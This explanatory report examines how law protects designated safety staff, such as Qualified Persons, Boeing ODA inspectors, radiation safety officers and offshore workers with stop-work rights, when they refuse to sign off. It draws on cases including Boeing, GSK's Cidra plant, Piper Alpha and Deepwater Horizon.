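# Legal protection for designated safety staff who refuse to release, sign off or continue operations

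## Which safety post holders can refuse, and what is used against them

In aviation, pharmaceuticals, nuclear power and offshore oil and gas, the law assigns certain safety decisions to particular people inside a company. A batch of medicine cannot go on sale in the EU or the UK until a named individual, the Qualified Person (QP), has certified it. An airliner in Europe cannot return to service after maintenance until an authorised engineer has signed for the work. Titles vary by industry, but "designated safety person", or "post holder" for short, covers them all. The employer pays and appraises these people and can usually dismiss them. Legal protection for post holders consists of rules meant to stop an employer from using that power to get a signature.

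A case at Boeing illustrates how safety staff are pressured to sign off. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees inspect and approve the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf, under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Sometime between September 2023 and February 2024, a member of Boeing's ODA unit determined that a 737 MAX did not comply with the applicable standards. A Boeing employee from outside the unit pressed the member to sign it off so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319, but that sum also covers hundreds of quality violations and matters related to the door plug that blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, so it does not show how much of the total was for pressuring the ODA member.

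An employer can respond to a refusal in several ways. If a Qualified Person (QP) will not certify a batch due to ship on Friday, for example, managers can correct the fault and present the batch again, as the rules intend. They can also argue with the QP, ask another QP named on the same licence, or ship without a certificate and hope that no inspector notices. Or they can accept the delay and penalise the QP later, at the annual appraisal or in the next reorganisation, when nothing in the batch record will connect the decision to the refusal.

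### The posts

| Industry | Post | Who appoints | What the holder decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | ODA unit member (US) | The manufacturer, under an FAA authorisation | Whether a design, part or aircraft meets FAA requirements |
| Aviation | Maintenance certifying staff (EU, UK) | The maintenance company, usually from engineers whom the aviation authority has licensed | Whether an aircraft can return to service after maintenance |
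| Pharmaceuticals | Qualified Person (EU, UK) | The manufacturer, with the regulator's approval | Whether each batch can leave for sale or clinical trial |
| Pharmaceuticals | Quality control unit (US) | The manufacturer | Whether to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished drugs |
| Nuclear | Quality assurance staff | The plant operator or its contractor | Whether work and components meet the quality requirements |
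| Nuclear and radiation | Radiation safety officer (US) | The licence holder's management; the licence normally names the officer | Whether work with radioactive material is safe to continue |
| Offshore | Person with ultimate work authority (US) | The operator | The final word on operational safety at the facility |
| Offshore | Elected safety representative (UK, Norway) | The workforce, by election | Whether to take up a hazard with management or the regulator; in Norway, also whether to halt dangerous work |

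Of these post holders, only the elected representative is not chosen by the employer. The regulator has some say over who fills the other posts, most visibly that of the QP. Candidates in the UK must pass an oral examination before a professional body, and as the training company RSSL explains, they can certify batches only after the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has approved a manufacturer's licence that lists them. The agency can therefore block unqualified candidates, but the company decides which qualified candidate to appoint. The regulator has less influence over the American quality control unit. The rules require a unit but no particular person in it, so a manufacturer can replace a difficult member without changing a licence.

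The posts also differ in how their holders refuse. A QP or an ODA unit member refuses by withholding a signature that management needs, and the product stays where it is. A radiation safety officer often has to interrupt work already under way, in front of the people doing it, so management may need only the officer's silence to continue.

### The forms of pressure

Pressure usually begins with the schedule. The FAA (2020) alleged that managers at Boeing's South Carolina plant had exerted undue pressure on ODA unit members or interfered with their work. HeraldNet's *FAA: Boeing pressured safety workers at S.C. aircraft plant* reports allegations that, over nearly two years, managers pressed staff to inspect an aircraft before it was ready, harassed them to speed up and threatened to replace them. Some managers allegedly waited outside an aircraft to track how long the inspection took. Persuasion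 can also be proper. A manager who thinks an odd test result is a laboratory error may be right, and under the Royal Society of Biology's *QP Code of Practice* (2025), the professional code for UK QPs, a QP should recognise the need to consult other experts about unusual results.

A direct order is more serious, and in some posts obeying it can put the holder's livelihood at risk. A UK QP who certifies a batch without ensuring that someone has made the necessary checks commits professional misconduct, even if the lapse was unintentional, and the regulator can delete the QP's name from the licence. A manager who orders a QP to certify such a batch therefore has good reason not to put the order in writing.

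An employer can override a refusal without disputing it by looking for a second signatory, and may well find one, because competent people disagree about what is acceptable. ECA Academy's *European QP Association Survey on the Certification of Batches with GMP Issues* reports that 44% of the 413 members who answered were prepared to certify a batch to avoid a shortage of the medicine, even when regulators had issued a formal statement of non-compliance against a site in its manufacturing chain. About 1,800 members received the survey, so the figure may not hold for the whole profession, and EU guidance does allow such releases where patients need a critical medicine. An employer can also bypass the QP entirely. ECA Academy's *Batch Release without a QP* describes a Spanish manufacturer that put products on the market with no QP involved until inspectors from the national medicines agency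 noticed.

Safety post holders can also face poor appraisals and lost pay, though the evidence here is less clear. In April 2024 the engineers' union SPEEA complained to the US National Labor Relations Board about Boeing's treatment of two engineers who also worked in the ODA programme. Fortune (2024) reported that the two had fought with supervisors for six months over company practices, which led to a re-evaluation of the engineering work. The union said that Boeing then gave them "identical" negative performance evaluations. Evaluations at Boeing determine raises, promotions and layoffs. Boeing replied that it had zero tolerance for retaliation. SPEEA (2024) accused the company of hiding information that would help clarify the case. Identical wording for two people is suspicious, but it is hard to tell from a low rating whether the motive was retaliation.

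The FAA met that difficulty in the South Carolina case, where it alleged, among other things, that Boeing had refused a promotion interview to a "highly qualified" ODA unit manager who had complained of undue pressure. Boeing paid the FAA $1.21 million to settle the two enforcement cases. In the *2021 Signed Interference Settlement Agreement* (2022), the FAA dropped the retaliation allegation after further investigating whether the evidence was adequate, and reduced the penalty by $33,333. That reduction is tiny for a company of Boeing's size, which suggests that even a proven case of this kind would have cost it very little.

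An independent panel later found that a restructuring at Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference but that retaliation remained possible, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking", according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). Congress had required the FAA to convene the panel under a 2020 aircraft certification law, and the panel conducted more than 250 interviews for its report, which the FAA published in 2024. ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* reports that some employees told the panel they had missed an expected raise after reporting safety concerns.

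An employer can reassign the person to another job and give the safety decision to someone else. A unit member returns to ordinary engineering, or a QP moves to a project role and a colleague is named on the licence instead. This is convenient for the employer because the person's salary and grade may stay the same, which leaves little for a court to compensate if it awards damages for lost earnings.

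The most severe measure is dismissal. Cheryl Eckard was a global quality assurance manager at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). In April 2003 she reported high risks at its plant in Cidra, Puerto Rico, including product mix-ups and microbial contamination of the water system. She also reported that the diabetes drug Avandamet had been chronically too strong or too weak since its launch, and suggested a possible recall. Slides by her lawyers, Getnick & Getnick (2014), say she was fired in May 2003. Eckard told reporters that GSK fired her after she had repeatedly taken the problems to her superiors and the compliance department (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2010). The dates come from her side, but a later criminal case confirmed much of what she had reported. A GSK subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to charges over adulterated drugs from the plant, and the company paid $750 million in all,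 according to the US Department of Justice announcement *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty & Pay $750 Million*.

### Why a post holder is not an ordinary whistleblower

An ordinary whistleblower reports a problem that is not part of their job. For example, an accountant who learns of contaminated water at a factory can keep quiet or report it, often anonymously. The factory's Qualified Person (QP) has to decide whether to release the batch, because that is the QP's job. Everyone concerned knows who refused, usually within the hour, so anonymous hotlines don't help. A UK QP under undue pressure can ask a professional body for confidential advice, preferably after telling the employer, but the refusal itself is not confidential.

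A Qualified Person (QP) may lose the job for refusing to sign, but may also lose the right to practise for giving in. The accountant who says nothing about the water will seldom face a regulator. In August 2026 the MHRA moved to withdraw a manufacturer's certificates of good manufacturing practice (MHRA, 2026). The critical deficiencies it listed included the QPs' failure to ensure that each batch had been made and checked as the rules require.

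Because refusing is part of a post holder's job, an employer can describe a refusal as bad work, saying the post holder was too slow, too rigid or wrong about the standard. Sometimes the description will be fair. The survey of European QPs suggests that two conscientious people can disagree about the same non-compliance, and no employer should have to keep a post holder who refuses everything. A tribunal must then separate punishment for refusing from criticism of how the person exercised judgement, using documents mostly written by the employer. Legislators mostly wrote whistleblower laws with disclosures in mind, so these laws may not cover a refusal that reveals nothing new.

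### Employment law in plain words

Most American employees work "at will", which means the employer can fire them at any time, for any reason or none, unless a statute, a contract or a court-made exception forbids that reason. The law firm Modrall Sperling (2014), which represented the employer, describes a worker at a large pharmaceutical company who said it had fired her for raising safety concerns about a device for collecting blood plasma. The company said it had fired her for falsifying records. The judge dismissed her claim of retaliatory discharge before trial. The jury then found that she was an at-will employee with no employment contract, and rejected the rest of her case.

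In the UK and Ireland, an employer needs a proper reason to dismiss someone and must act fairly in relying on it, though employees usually have to serve a qualifying period before they can claim unfair dismissal. Some reasons, including whistleblowing, make a dismissal automatically unfair. Employment Cases Update's *Blackbay Ventures Ltd T/A Chemistree v Gahir* reports the case of a Responsible Pharmacist, the person legally in charge of a UK pharmacy. The tribunal found that the company dismissed her because it resented her questions about its practices, and that finding survived an appeal.

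Much depends on who bears the burden of proof, because that side loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. Jackson Lewis' *Jury Finds Plaintiff Failed to Prove He Engaged in Activity* describes a US case in which a sales manager at a life sciences company had to show that retaliation was more likely than not the cause of his dismissal, and failed. UK tribunals ask whether the disclosure was the reason, or the principal reason, for the dismissal. The claimant lost on that question in the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *O Argence-Lafon v Ark Syndicate Management Limited* (2025). Some US safety statutes require the worker to show only that the report or refusal was a contributing factor.

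A dismissal claim can fail if the employer had a second reason for the dismissal, even when it also retaliated. *Adjudication Reference: ADJ-00034384*, a decision of Ireland's Workplace Relations Commission, concerns a manager at Roche who monitored the safety of medicines. In 2019 he reported marketing leaflets that resembled the approved patient information but seemed to him, in some cases, less explicit about the risks. The commission awarded him €8,000 because Roche had penalised him for a disclosure to the medicines regulator (RTÉ, *Roche must pay whistleblower €8,000 compensation*), but it rejected his complaint of unfair dismissal. Roche had dismissed him in 2022 for emailing hundreds of documents to outside addresses, including his brother's, according to The Irish Times (2023).

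Nearly all of these remedies compensate for a dismissal rather than prevent it. This matters for a safety post because an employer willing to pay damages can replace the post holder with someone who may sign the next morning. Eckard lost her job in 2003, and the guilty plea came in 2010. Her lawyers put the Cidra plant's output at $5.5 billion a year, so the $750 million that GSK eventually paid equalled about seven weeks of output. Winning does not always end the wait. In *Dr James Mullen v Melian Dialogue Research Limited* (Employment Appeal Tribunal, 2025), a successful whistleblower had to go back to a fresh tribunal because the first had made errors in assessing the award.

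Preventing a dismissal takes stronger rules, such as a dismissal bar, which makes the dismissal invalid except on narrow grounds, so the post holder stays in place during the dispute. UK law has a weaker protection called interim relief. At a quick hearing, a judge considers whether a whistleblowing claim is likely to succeed and, if so, can keep the employee's contract in force until the full trial. Employment Tribunals' *Dr J Ndikum v Chiesi Ltd* (2026) records one such application against a drug company. Such an order keeps the employee's salary coming, but it need not return them to the role in which they sign off releases.

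Anyone who wants to build a protection for post holders, or to judge an existing one, has eight steps to work through:

1. Decide what the post holder can stop, and who can override the decision.
2. Separate the post from production in its reporting line, pay and appraisal.
3. Forbid pressure, and penalise the employer who applies it.
4. Give the post holder a direct line to the regulator.
5. Restrict removal from the post before it happens.
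6. Check which refusals the anti-retaliation laws cover.
7. Establish how a dismissed post holder can bring a claim, by what deadline and with what proof.
8. Test whether the people in the posts feel free to refuse.

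## Deciding what the post holder can stop, and who can override them

The designer of a safety post must first decide how much power it carries. With a veto, work cannot proceed until the post holder signs off, while a stop-work power lets work continue unless the post holder halts it. A right to advise leaves the decision with management.

Some post holders have only the right to advise. The federal quality criteria for American nuclear power plants give quality assurance staff the authority to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that colleagues carry them out. The criteria do not list a power to stop work, though a plant's own procedures may add one. An elected safety representative on a British platform can raise a hazard with the manager, who then decides.

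### Vetoes over medicines and aircraft

The QP has the clearest veto. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), the EU's basic law on medicines for people, requires every licensed manufacturer to have at least one QP permanently at its disposal. Under Article 51, the QP must certify in a register that each batch meets the legal requirements. PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations* explains that this rule covers exports as well as sales. The manufacturer must keep the register for at least five years and show it to inspectors. These article numbers may change, because the European Parliament (2024) has voted on a proposal to repeal and replace the directive.

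No QP can personally check everything behind a batch, so the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the part of the EU manufacturing guide on batch release, divides the work. According to the training provider's summary, *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*, the QP must personally ensure that certain core duties are fulfilled. Others can do the work behind a further 21 responsibilities, and the QP can rely on the company's quality system for these if there is "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". A QP who has lost confidence in the laboratory's records therefore has grounds to refuse release without proving that anything is wrong with the medicine.

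The American quality control unit has similarly broad power and can use it earlier. eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations, lets the unit approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels, half-finished material and finished drugs, including drugs that another company makes under contract. eCFR's *Production record review* also requires the unit to review and approve all production and control records. But the authority belongs to the unit as a whole, so if an analyst wants to reject a batch and the head of the unit approves it, the unit has approved it.

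In European aviation, authorised certifying staff exercise their veto by refusing to sign a certificate of release to service. They sign it on the maintenance company's behalf once they have verified that mechanics have properly done all the work ordered and that no known fault endangers the flight.

American airlines must also have a second person inspect the most critical work. Under eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, each airline lists these "required inspections" in its own manual. The list must include at least all work that could endanger the aircraft if done badly or with the wrong part. Nobody may inspect their own work, and the airline must keep a record of authorised inspectors by name. An inspector can veto only the work that the manual lists for required inspection.

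### Powers to stop work in hospitals and offshore

An American hospital that uses radioactive material on patients must appoint a radiation safety officer. eCFR's *Medical Use of Byproduct Material* requires the hospital to give the officer enough authority, time and resources to identify problems, begin corrective action and "stop unsafe operations", but does not define how much authority is enough. A physician signs for each treatment, not the officer. The officer does have one veto, over changes to the radiation protection programme that the hospital makes without the regulator's approval. Management must also approve these changes.

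The wording is stronger for industrial radiography, where crews use radioactive sources to look for flaws in metal. FindLaw's *Radiation Safety Officer for industrial radiography* reproduces the officer's duty to "assume control" of corrective actions, including stopping operations when necessary, so the officer does not have to persuade the crew's supervisor first.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which writes both rules, may soon widen what hospital radiation safety officers can refuse. In July 2026 it published a proposal, *Reducing Barriers to Medical Use Licensing* (2026), and took comments until 10 September. When the NRC licenses a hospital, it currently confirms the training of physicians who use radioactive material for certain diagnostic purposes. According to accompanying guidance from NRC staff, the agency would stop doing this under the proposal, and hospitals would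 have to give the radiation safety officer the authority to verify that training instead. The NRC could still check the hospital's process at an inspection. An officer might then have to turn away a senior doctor whom the employer wants to start immediately, a refusal that the NRC can make today.

eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, the rules for offshore oil and gas operations in US federal waters, requires operators to let all personnel, including contractors, stop work or decline a task when there is "imminent risk or danger". This covers any condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone who receives a notice to stop must comply immediately. The operator must grant this authority "without fear of reprisal", but the rule provides no remedy for a worker who suffers reprisal.

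Work can resume when the person with ultimate work authority, who makes the final decisions on the facility, determines that the danger does not exist or has passed. In an emergency, the same person may take whatever action they judge most effective. The offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), introduced both powers in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013). BSEE (2025) put a further revision of the safety management rules on its agenda, but amendments to neighbouring sections in June 2026 did not change either power.

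In Norway, an elected safety representative may halt work if they consider that employees' lives or health are in immediate danger and that nothing else can avert it, according to the Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority's *The safety representative's right to halt dangerous work*. The halt lasts until the authority, rather than the employer, decides whether the work can continue. The representative must report the halt and the reason to the employer without delay, and may halt only as much work as the danger requires. The representative is not liable for the employer's losses. Few people would use the right without this protection, because a day's lost production on an offshore installation can cost more than a representative will earn in a lifetime.

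### Ways round a refusal

An employer can get around a refusal by finding another signatory, replacing the person, redefining the task so that the refusal no longer applies, or obtaining a ruling from someone with higher authority. The available routes differ by industry, and some leave almost no record.

| Post | Who can clear the way | Record the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified Person (EU) | Another QP | The second QP's certificate |
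| Quality control unit (US) | Another member of the unit | The unit's approval |
| Certifying staff (EU) | Another authorised engineer | The release certificate |
| Required inspector (US) | An inspection supervisor, or the manager over both inspection and maintenance | The identity of whoever approved the work |
| Radiation safety officer (US, medical) | A replacement officer | A notice to the regulator, up to 30 days later |
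| Any offshore worker (US) | The person with ultimate work authority | A written decision to resume work |
| Safety representative (Norway) | The regulator | The regulator's decision |

The easiest way to hide an override is to have a second QP sign. A large manufacturer may have several QPs. The register records certificates, so if one QP refuses a batch on Tuesday and another certifies it on Wednesday, it will show an ordinary release. The directive does not require the second QP to know about the refusal, let alone respond to it. Article 48 also allows a qualified licence holder to act as the company's own QP, in which case the person who can veto the release is also the person who wants the sale.

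American aviation law is more explicit about who can override an inspector. An airline's manual must contain procedures to prevent anyone from countermanding an inspector except the inspection unit's own supervisors or a manager with overall responsibility for both inspection and maintenance. A maintenance foreman whose aircraft is late therefore cannot overrule the inspector, but a manager two or three levels up can, and that manager is also accountable for the delay. The rule does not require the manager to write down a reason, but an airline could require one in its manual. That would make an override harder and give the inspector a document to produce in any later dispute.

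Redefining the task can be legitimate. Annex 16 allows a QP to consider certifying a batch after an unexpected departure from the approved process, if the product still meets its registered specifications and the company has investigated. European certifying staff can release an aircraft with some of the ordered work unfinished, if the aircraft remains within approved limits and the certificate mentions the omission. Redefinition becomes a problem when management chooses the definition to suit the schedule. For example, an airline could take an awkward item off its list of required inspections, although the law sets a minimum for that list. On an American platform, a worker's right to stop depends on whether the danger is "imminent", so a supervisor can argue that a real danger is not yet imminent.

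Replacing the post holder is slower, at least on paper. An American hospital must obtain a licence amendment before it changes its radiation safety officer. But it can appoint a qualified temporary officer for up to 60 days a year, and need only notify the regulator within 30 days. So a hospital could have someone else in the role the day after a refusal, and the regulator might learn of it a month later. The hospital need not give a reason for the change in its notice. Offshore, ultimate work authority can pass to another person as long as everyone on the facility knows who holds it.

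Regulators' rulings leave the best record of these disputes, and Norway produced two in 2026. On 6 July, a chief safety representative halted the transport of workers to Vår Energi's offshore installations in AW189 helicopters. The case went to Havtil, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, which is responsible for safety and the working environment in the offshore petroleum industry (Sveen, 2024, *NORSOK S-002*). Havtil (2026) explained that when the employer disagrees with a halt, the agency must decide whether a danger objectively exists. It lifted the halt. In a parallel decision for the oil company Equinor, Havtil (2026) wrote that the right to halt work is tied to an acute situation in which nothing else can avert the danger.

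The representative has to consider the danger immediate, while the regulator decides whether it exists. The regulator may find no danger even when the representative has used the right properly. The employer cannot simply order work to restart. Only the Labour Inspection Authority can end a stoppage in an ordinary Norwegian workplace, according to *Safety representative*, a staff guide from the Norwegian university NTNU. This disrupts employers' operations, since helicopters stay on the ground while officials decide.

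### Piper Alpha

On the night of 6 July 1988, gas condensate leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform operated by Occidental, and 167 people died. It was the worst offshore disaster on record, and it involved platforms whose managers could have stopped production but did not. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990.

Piper Alpha sent its oil ashore through a pipeline shared with two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan. Both kept producing after their managers knew of the fire. Their oil kept the shared line under pressure, which could push oil back towards the burning platform. About twenty minutes after the first explosion, the heat at Piper Alpha ruptured a gas pipeline from Tartan, and the fire became far larger.

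Each platform had an installation manager who was legally responsible for safety there, but no one offshore was in charge of all three. Although a senior colleague urged Claymore's manager to shut down, he held off while he tried to reach the company's managers on shore. Cullen attributed the delay mainly to the managers being unprepared for an emergency on a platform connected to their own. They misjudged how serious the fire was and how their own production might be affecting it. He did not attribute the delay to fear of dismissal. He recommended that operators make the ability to command a criterion for selecting installation managers, and that managers practise emergency decisions in exercises.

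Unclear authority made the misjudgement worse. Even a manager who is sure of the power to shut down may telephone the shore first if stopping is very expensive and the emergency is on another platform. The current American rule addresses part of this problem by requiring the operator to identify one person with ultimate work authority over the entire operation when several facilities are attached and working together, or work close to one another. The rule's wording probably would not cover Claymore and Piper Alpha, which were more than 30 kilometres apart and joined by a pipeline.

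### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was closing off BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico when the well blew out, killing 11 people. Federal law did not yet require a stop-work right. BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, both had policies that allowed any worker to stop an unsafe job, but nobody did so in time. The federal offshore regulator's 2011 investigation report listed the crew's failure to stop work after repeated warnings as a contributing cause.

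The clearest warning came from a negative pressure test, which shows whether the cement at the bottom of a well is holding. The crew lowers the pressure inside the well, and if it climbs again, oil or gas is probably getting in. On the rig it climbed repeatedly, at one point to 1,400 pounds per square inch. Some of the crew attributed the reading to a harmless effect of heavy fluid higher up. They repeated the test on a different pipe, saw no flow, and accepted the result, although the first pipe still showed 1,400 pounds. They then went on replacing the heavy drilling mud, which had been holding the oil and gas down, with seawater.

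The presidential commission on the spill, which also reported in 2011, treated this mainly as a failure to recognize the danger. BP had no standard procedure for running or interpreting the test, federal rules did not require one, and nobody on the rig called the engineers on shore for a second opinion on the odd readings. People who believe a well is sealed have no reason to use a right to stop dangerous work.

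The commission also found signs of fear in a safety culture survey that Transocean had ordered for its rigs and that was carried out on Deepwater Horizon a few weeks before the blowout. About 46% of the crew members surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, although the survey also found the rig relatively strong in many core aspects of safety management. The figure suggests that a stop-work policy alone had not convinced the crew that they could safely raise concerns, but it does not show that anyone kept quiet on 20 April for fear of losing their job.

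The US Coast Guard's report (2011) found that the Deepwater Horizon had a dual command. Transocean's installation manager was in charge while the rig was connected to the well, and the captain took over in an emergency. After the explosions, the handover did not happen at once, and the captain asked the installation manager for permission to disconnect the rig from the well. The well had blown out by then, so a clearer chain of command might have limited the disaster but could not have prevented it.

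The 2013 rule on ultimate work authority directly addresses that confusion. It helps less with the pressure test, because a worker must still recognise an imminent danger before stopping work. A veto would suit the test better, because the crew could not remove the mud until a named person had certified that the test had passed. But BP's supervisors on the rig accepted the result, and they might well have certified it. The veto would have helped only if its holder had known how to read the test and had been free enough from schedule pressure to call it a failure.

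### Whether one person should hold the veto

The usual objection to a sole veto is the bottleneck it creates. If the only QP is ill, medicines wait in a warehouse, and a patient may go without treatment for reasons unrelated to safety. A sole veto also gives the employer a strong incentive to appoint someone compliant, since only one person has to agree to a release. Approval by the regulator does not remove that incentive, because an examination can test a candidate's knowledge of manufacturing but not their willingness to refuse a chief executive.

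Adding more veto holders solves the first problem but can worsen the second. In the survey of European QPs described earlier, 44% were prepared to certify a batch despite a non-compliant site. If a manufacturer had three QPs drawn at random from the respondents and could ask each in turn, the chance that at least one would sign would be about 82% (1 − 0.56³). If all three had to agree, the chance of release would be only about 9% (0.44³). These figures are only illustrative, because real colleagues influence one another and some of those releases would be lawful and good for patients. But the number of signatures required matters as much as the number of people who can sign.

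A better way to avoid the bottleneck is to allow deputies but restrict when they can act. A deputy could sign freely when the post holder is absent. When the post holder has refused, the deputy would have to read the written refusal, answer it and sign the answer, and the regulator would receive both documents. A company could still overcome an unreasonable refusal, but looking for someone else willing to sign would be riskier because the deputy could not claim to be unaware of the post holder's reasons.

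The right design also depends on how much harm a delay could do. A batch of tablets can usually sit in a warehouse for a week while two experts disagree, so a veto does little harm unless the medicine is scarce. If it is scarce, the regulator is better placed than the manufacturer to weigh a shortage against a defect. When a well may be about to blow out, there is no time for written answers, so whoever sees the danger first must have the power to stop operations, and the employer can object only afterwards.

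## Separating the post from production: reporting line, pay and appraisal

A post holder may have the power to stop an aircraft and still depend on the manager who wants it delivered. Suppose an inspector refuses three aircraft in a year, and the head of the assembly line writes the inspector's appraisal. The manager knows what each late delivery cost, but nobody can identify an accident that a refusal prevented. Even a fair-minded manager may therefore rate the inspector below a colleague who signed everything, and the inspector will know this when deciding whether to refuse.

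The remedy is to keep anyone who gains from a release out of career decisions about the person who can withhold it. No company can do this completely, because all reporting lines meet at the chief executive or below. But a drafter can decide how high they meet, and who controls pay, appraisal, redundancy ranking and budget below that point.

### What the rules require

| Rule | What the employer must provide | Where safety and production first share a boss |
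|---|---|---|
| US nuclear quality assurance | Enough independence from cost and schedule | Up to the operator, if independence survives |
| US airline inspection | An inspection unit separate from maintenance | The manager over both |
| EU aviation safety management | A safety manager with direct access to the accountable manager | Often the accountable manager |
| EU medicines manufacturing | Heads of production and quality control who are independent of each other | Usually the head of the site |
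| International shipping | A designated person ashore with direct access to top management | Up to the company |

None of these rules settles who sets the post holder's pay or writes the appraisal.

The nuclear rule comes closest to addressing the problem. Criterion I of the NRC's quality assurance criteria, in Appendix B to Part 50 of its regulations, requires quality assurance staff to report to a management level that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". Those responsible for carrying out the quality assurance programme must also have direct access to whatever level of management they need. But the criterion lets operators organise the work in various ways and does not define "sufficient". An operator needs the NRC's approval before it reduces the commitments in its programme, but a reorganisation does not count as a reduction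 if the staff keep the required independence. The operator decides first whether they do, and the NRC may check that decision later.

American airlines must separate required inspections from other maintenance below the level of the manager who runs both. Anyone performing a required inspection must be under the supervision and control of an inspection unit "at that time". Because this applies only during the inspection, a mechanic can work for the maintenance foreman for most of the week and inspect a colleague's work on Thursday under the inspection unit. The foreman may still write the mechanic's appraisal.

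European aviation rules rely more on access, requiring that the safety manager be able to go directly to the accountable manager, the executive with the authority to pay for whatever the rules require. This helps when a middle manager is blocking a repair, but less when the pressure to hurry comes from the accountable manager, who in a small airline may also be the safety manager.

In EU medicines manufacturing, the heads of production and quality control must be independent of each other, but both can report to a site director whose bonus depends on output. The Qualified Person (QP) is often a senior member of the quality department, though the manufacturing guide appears to allow even the head of production to hold the post. Some small manufacturers hire a QP on contract, who faces no appraisal but can lose the work if the company declines to renew.

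In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The company's captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers ashore had dismissed the idea. The International Safety Management Code, adopted after the disaster, requires each shipping company to designate a person ashore with direct access to the highest level of management. This person monitors the safety of each ship and ensures that it has adequate resources and support from shore. The code does not stop a company from giving the job to its fleet manager, who may also have to keep repair costs down.

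### Boeing's reporting lines

Boeing has changed its reporting lines several times since 2019, under closer scrutiny than most employers face. When members of its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) unit make findings for the FAA, they are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of the company, but they are still Boeing employees when they are appraised.

In the South Carolina case, which Boeing later settled, the FAA alleged, among other things, that staff in two ODA units had reported to managers outside the approved ODA structure from November 2017 to July 2019. It also alleged that Boeing had failed to place ODA administrators where they could effectively represent its interests as the regulator. The FAA nevertheless found that unit members had made sure aircraft were safe before issuing certificates.

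A regulator can enforce an approved reporting structure more easily than a ban on pressuring inspectors. Proving a breach of the structure takes little more than a list of approved positions and evidence of who supervised whom, whereas proving pressure means establishing what a manager said and how the inspector took it. The regulator can also act on a breach before anyone has given in to pressure.

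Boeing began to reorganise after two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. In 2019 it announced that all its engineers would report up to the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. In 2021 it separated the administration of the ODA from the design engineers and the business units. It also created the post of chief aerospace safety officer, reporting to the chief engineer. The ODA unit, with more than 1,000 people, became part of the safety officer's organisation. In the formal reporting structure, unit members were now further from the managers responsible for delivering aircraft.

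### What the expert panel found

The panel that Congress ordered worked from March 2023 to February 2024 and set out its evidence in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by the company and two unions. It also held more than 250 interviews, each lasting at least an hour, with FAA staff and with Boeing employees from line workers to a member of the board.

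This is unusually good evidence about how a reporting line works in practice, but it has limits. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel members had signed non-disclosure agreements, so the public report leaves out proprietary material. It also contains no figures comparing the raises or rankings of unit members who had refused with those of colleagues who had not. The interviews can therefore show that retaliation was possible and that people feared it, but not how often it happened.

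The panel's findings help explain why managers could still retaliate after the restructuring through salary and furlough ranking, which affects who is sent home first when work is short. Some engineering unit members had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The written procedures that the panel reviewed still described the previous structure, and none explained how the new one was supposed to work.

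The unit's annual audit was another weak point. FAA policy requires Boeing to audit its own unit members, and Boeing involved people from outside the unit in judging how well each engineering member had done the FAA's work. One of them was the member's company supervisor, who had authority over the member's pay and career. A supervisor who disliked a refusal could therefore criticise it in both the audit and the salary review. The panel recommended that Boeing and the FAA consider removing people from outside the unit from the audit.

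Some managers who decided on appraisals, pay and discipline might also have to investigate safety reports, including reports from their own part of the company. Some unit members said that after they raised concerns about interference or retaliation, their leaders treated them differently or changed their assignments when they hadn't requested it.

Even if a company's internal structure fully protects an inspector from its own managers, the company can still go to the regulator to have the inspector overruled. FAA staff described cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled a unit member without consulting that person.

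The panel also examined how Boeing set executive bonuses. In 2022 product safety was one of five parts of an operational score that had a 15% weight in the annual bonus formula. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4% of the final award. Losing that 4% would have made little difference to an executive, so the formula gave executives little reason to welcome a refusal that threatened the financial targets.

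Separation also caused problems. Some unit members and other engineers told the panel that they hesitated to discuss compliance with each other, and some people took heated technical arguments for interference. Unit members outside Washington state felt isolated. An inspector who first hears about a design when it is finished may have to refuse it over a problem that a conversation six months earlier would have fixed. A drafter should therefore keep control over the post holder's career separate from production, but leave colleagues free to argue about the work.

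### The two engineers

The SPEEA case shows how production managers might influence an appraisal without writing it. According to SPEEA (2024), the dispute began in 2022 over the analysis of on-board computer networks on the 777 and 787. After the FAA issued new guidance, two engineers working under the ODA insisted on redoing the analysis with different assumptions. Managers objected that this would cost money and delay production. The FAA backed the engineers, and Boeing eventually redid the work.

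The union's most serious allegation is that the two engineers received identical negative appraisals because managers on the 777 and 787, who had lost the argument and had to redo the work, asked for low ratings. The union says the engineers' own manager admitted this. If so, moving the engineers to a different supervisor would not have been enough, because the programme managers could have made the same request to the new one.

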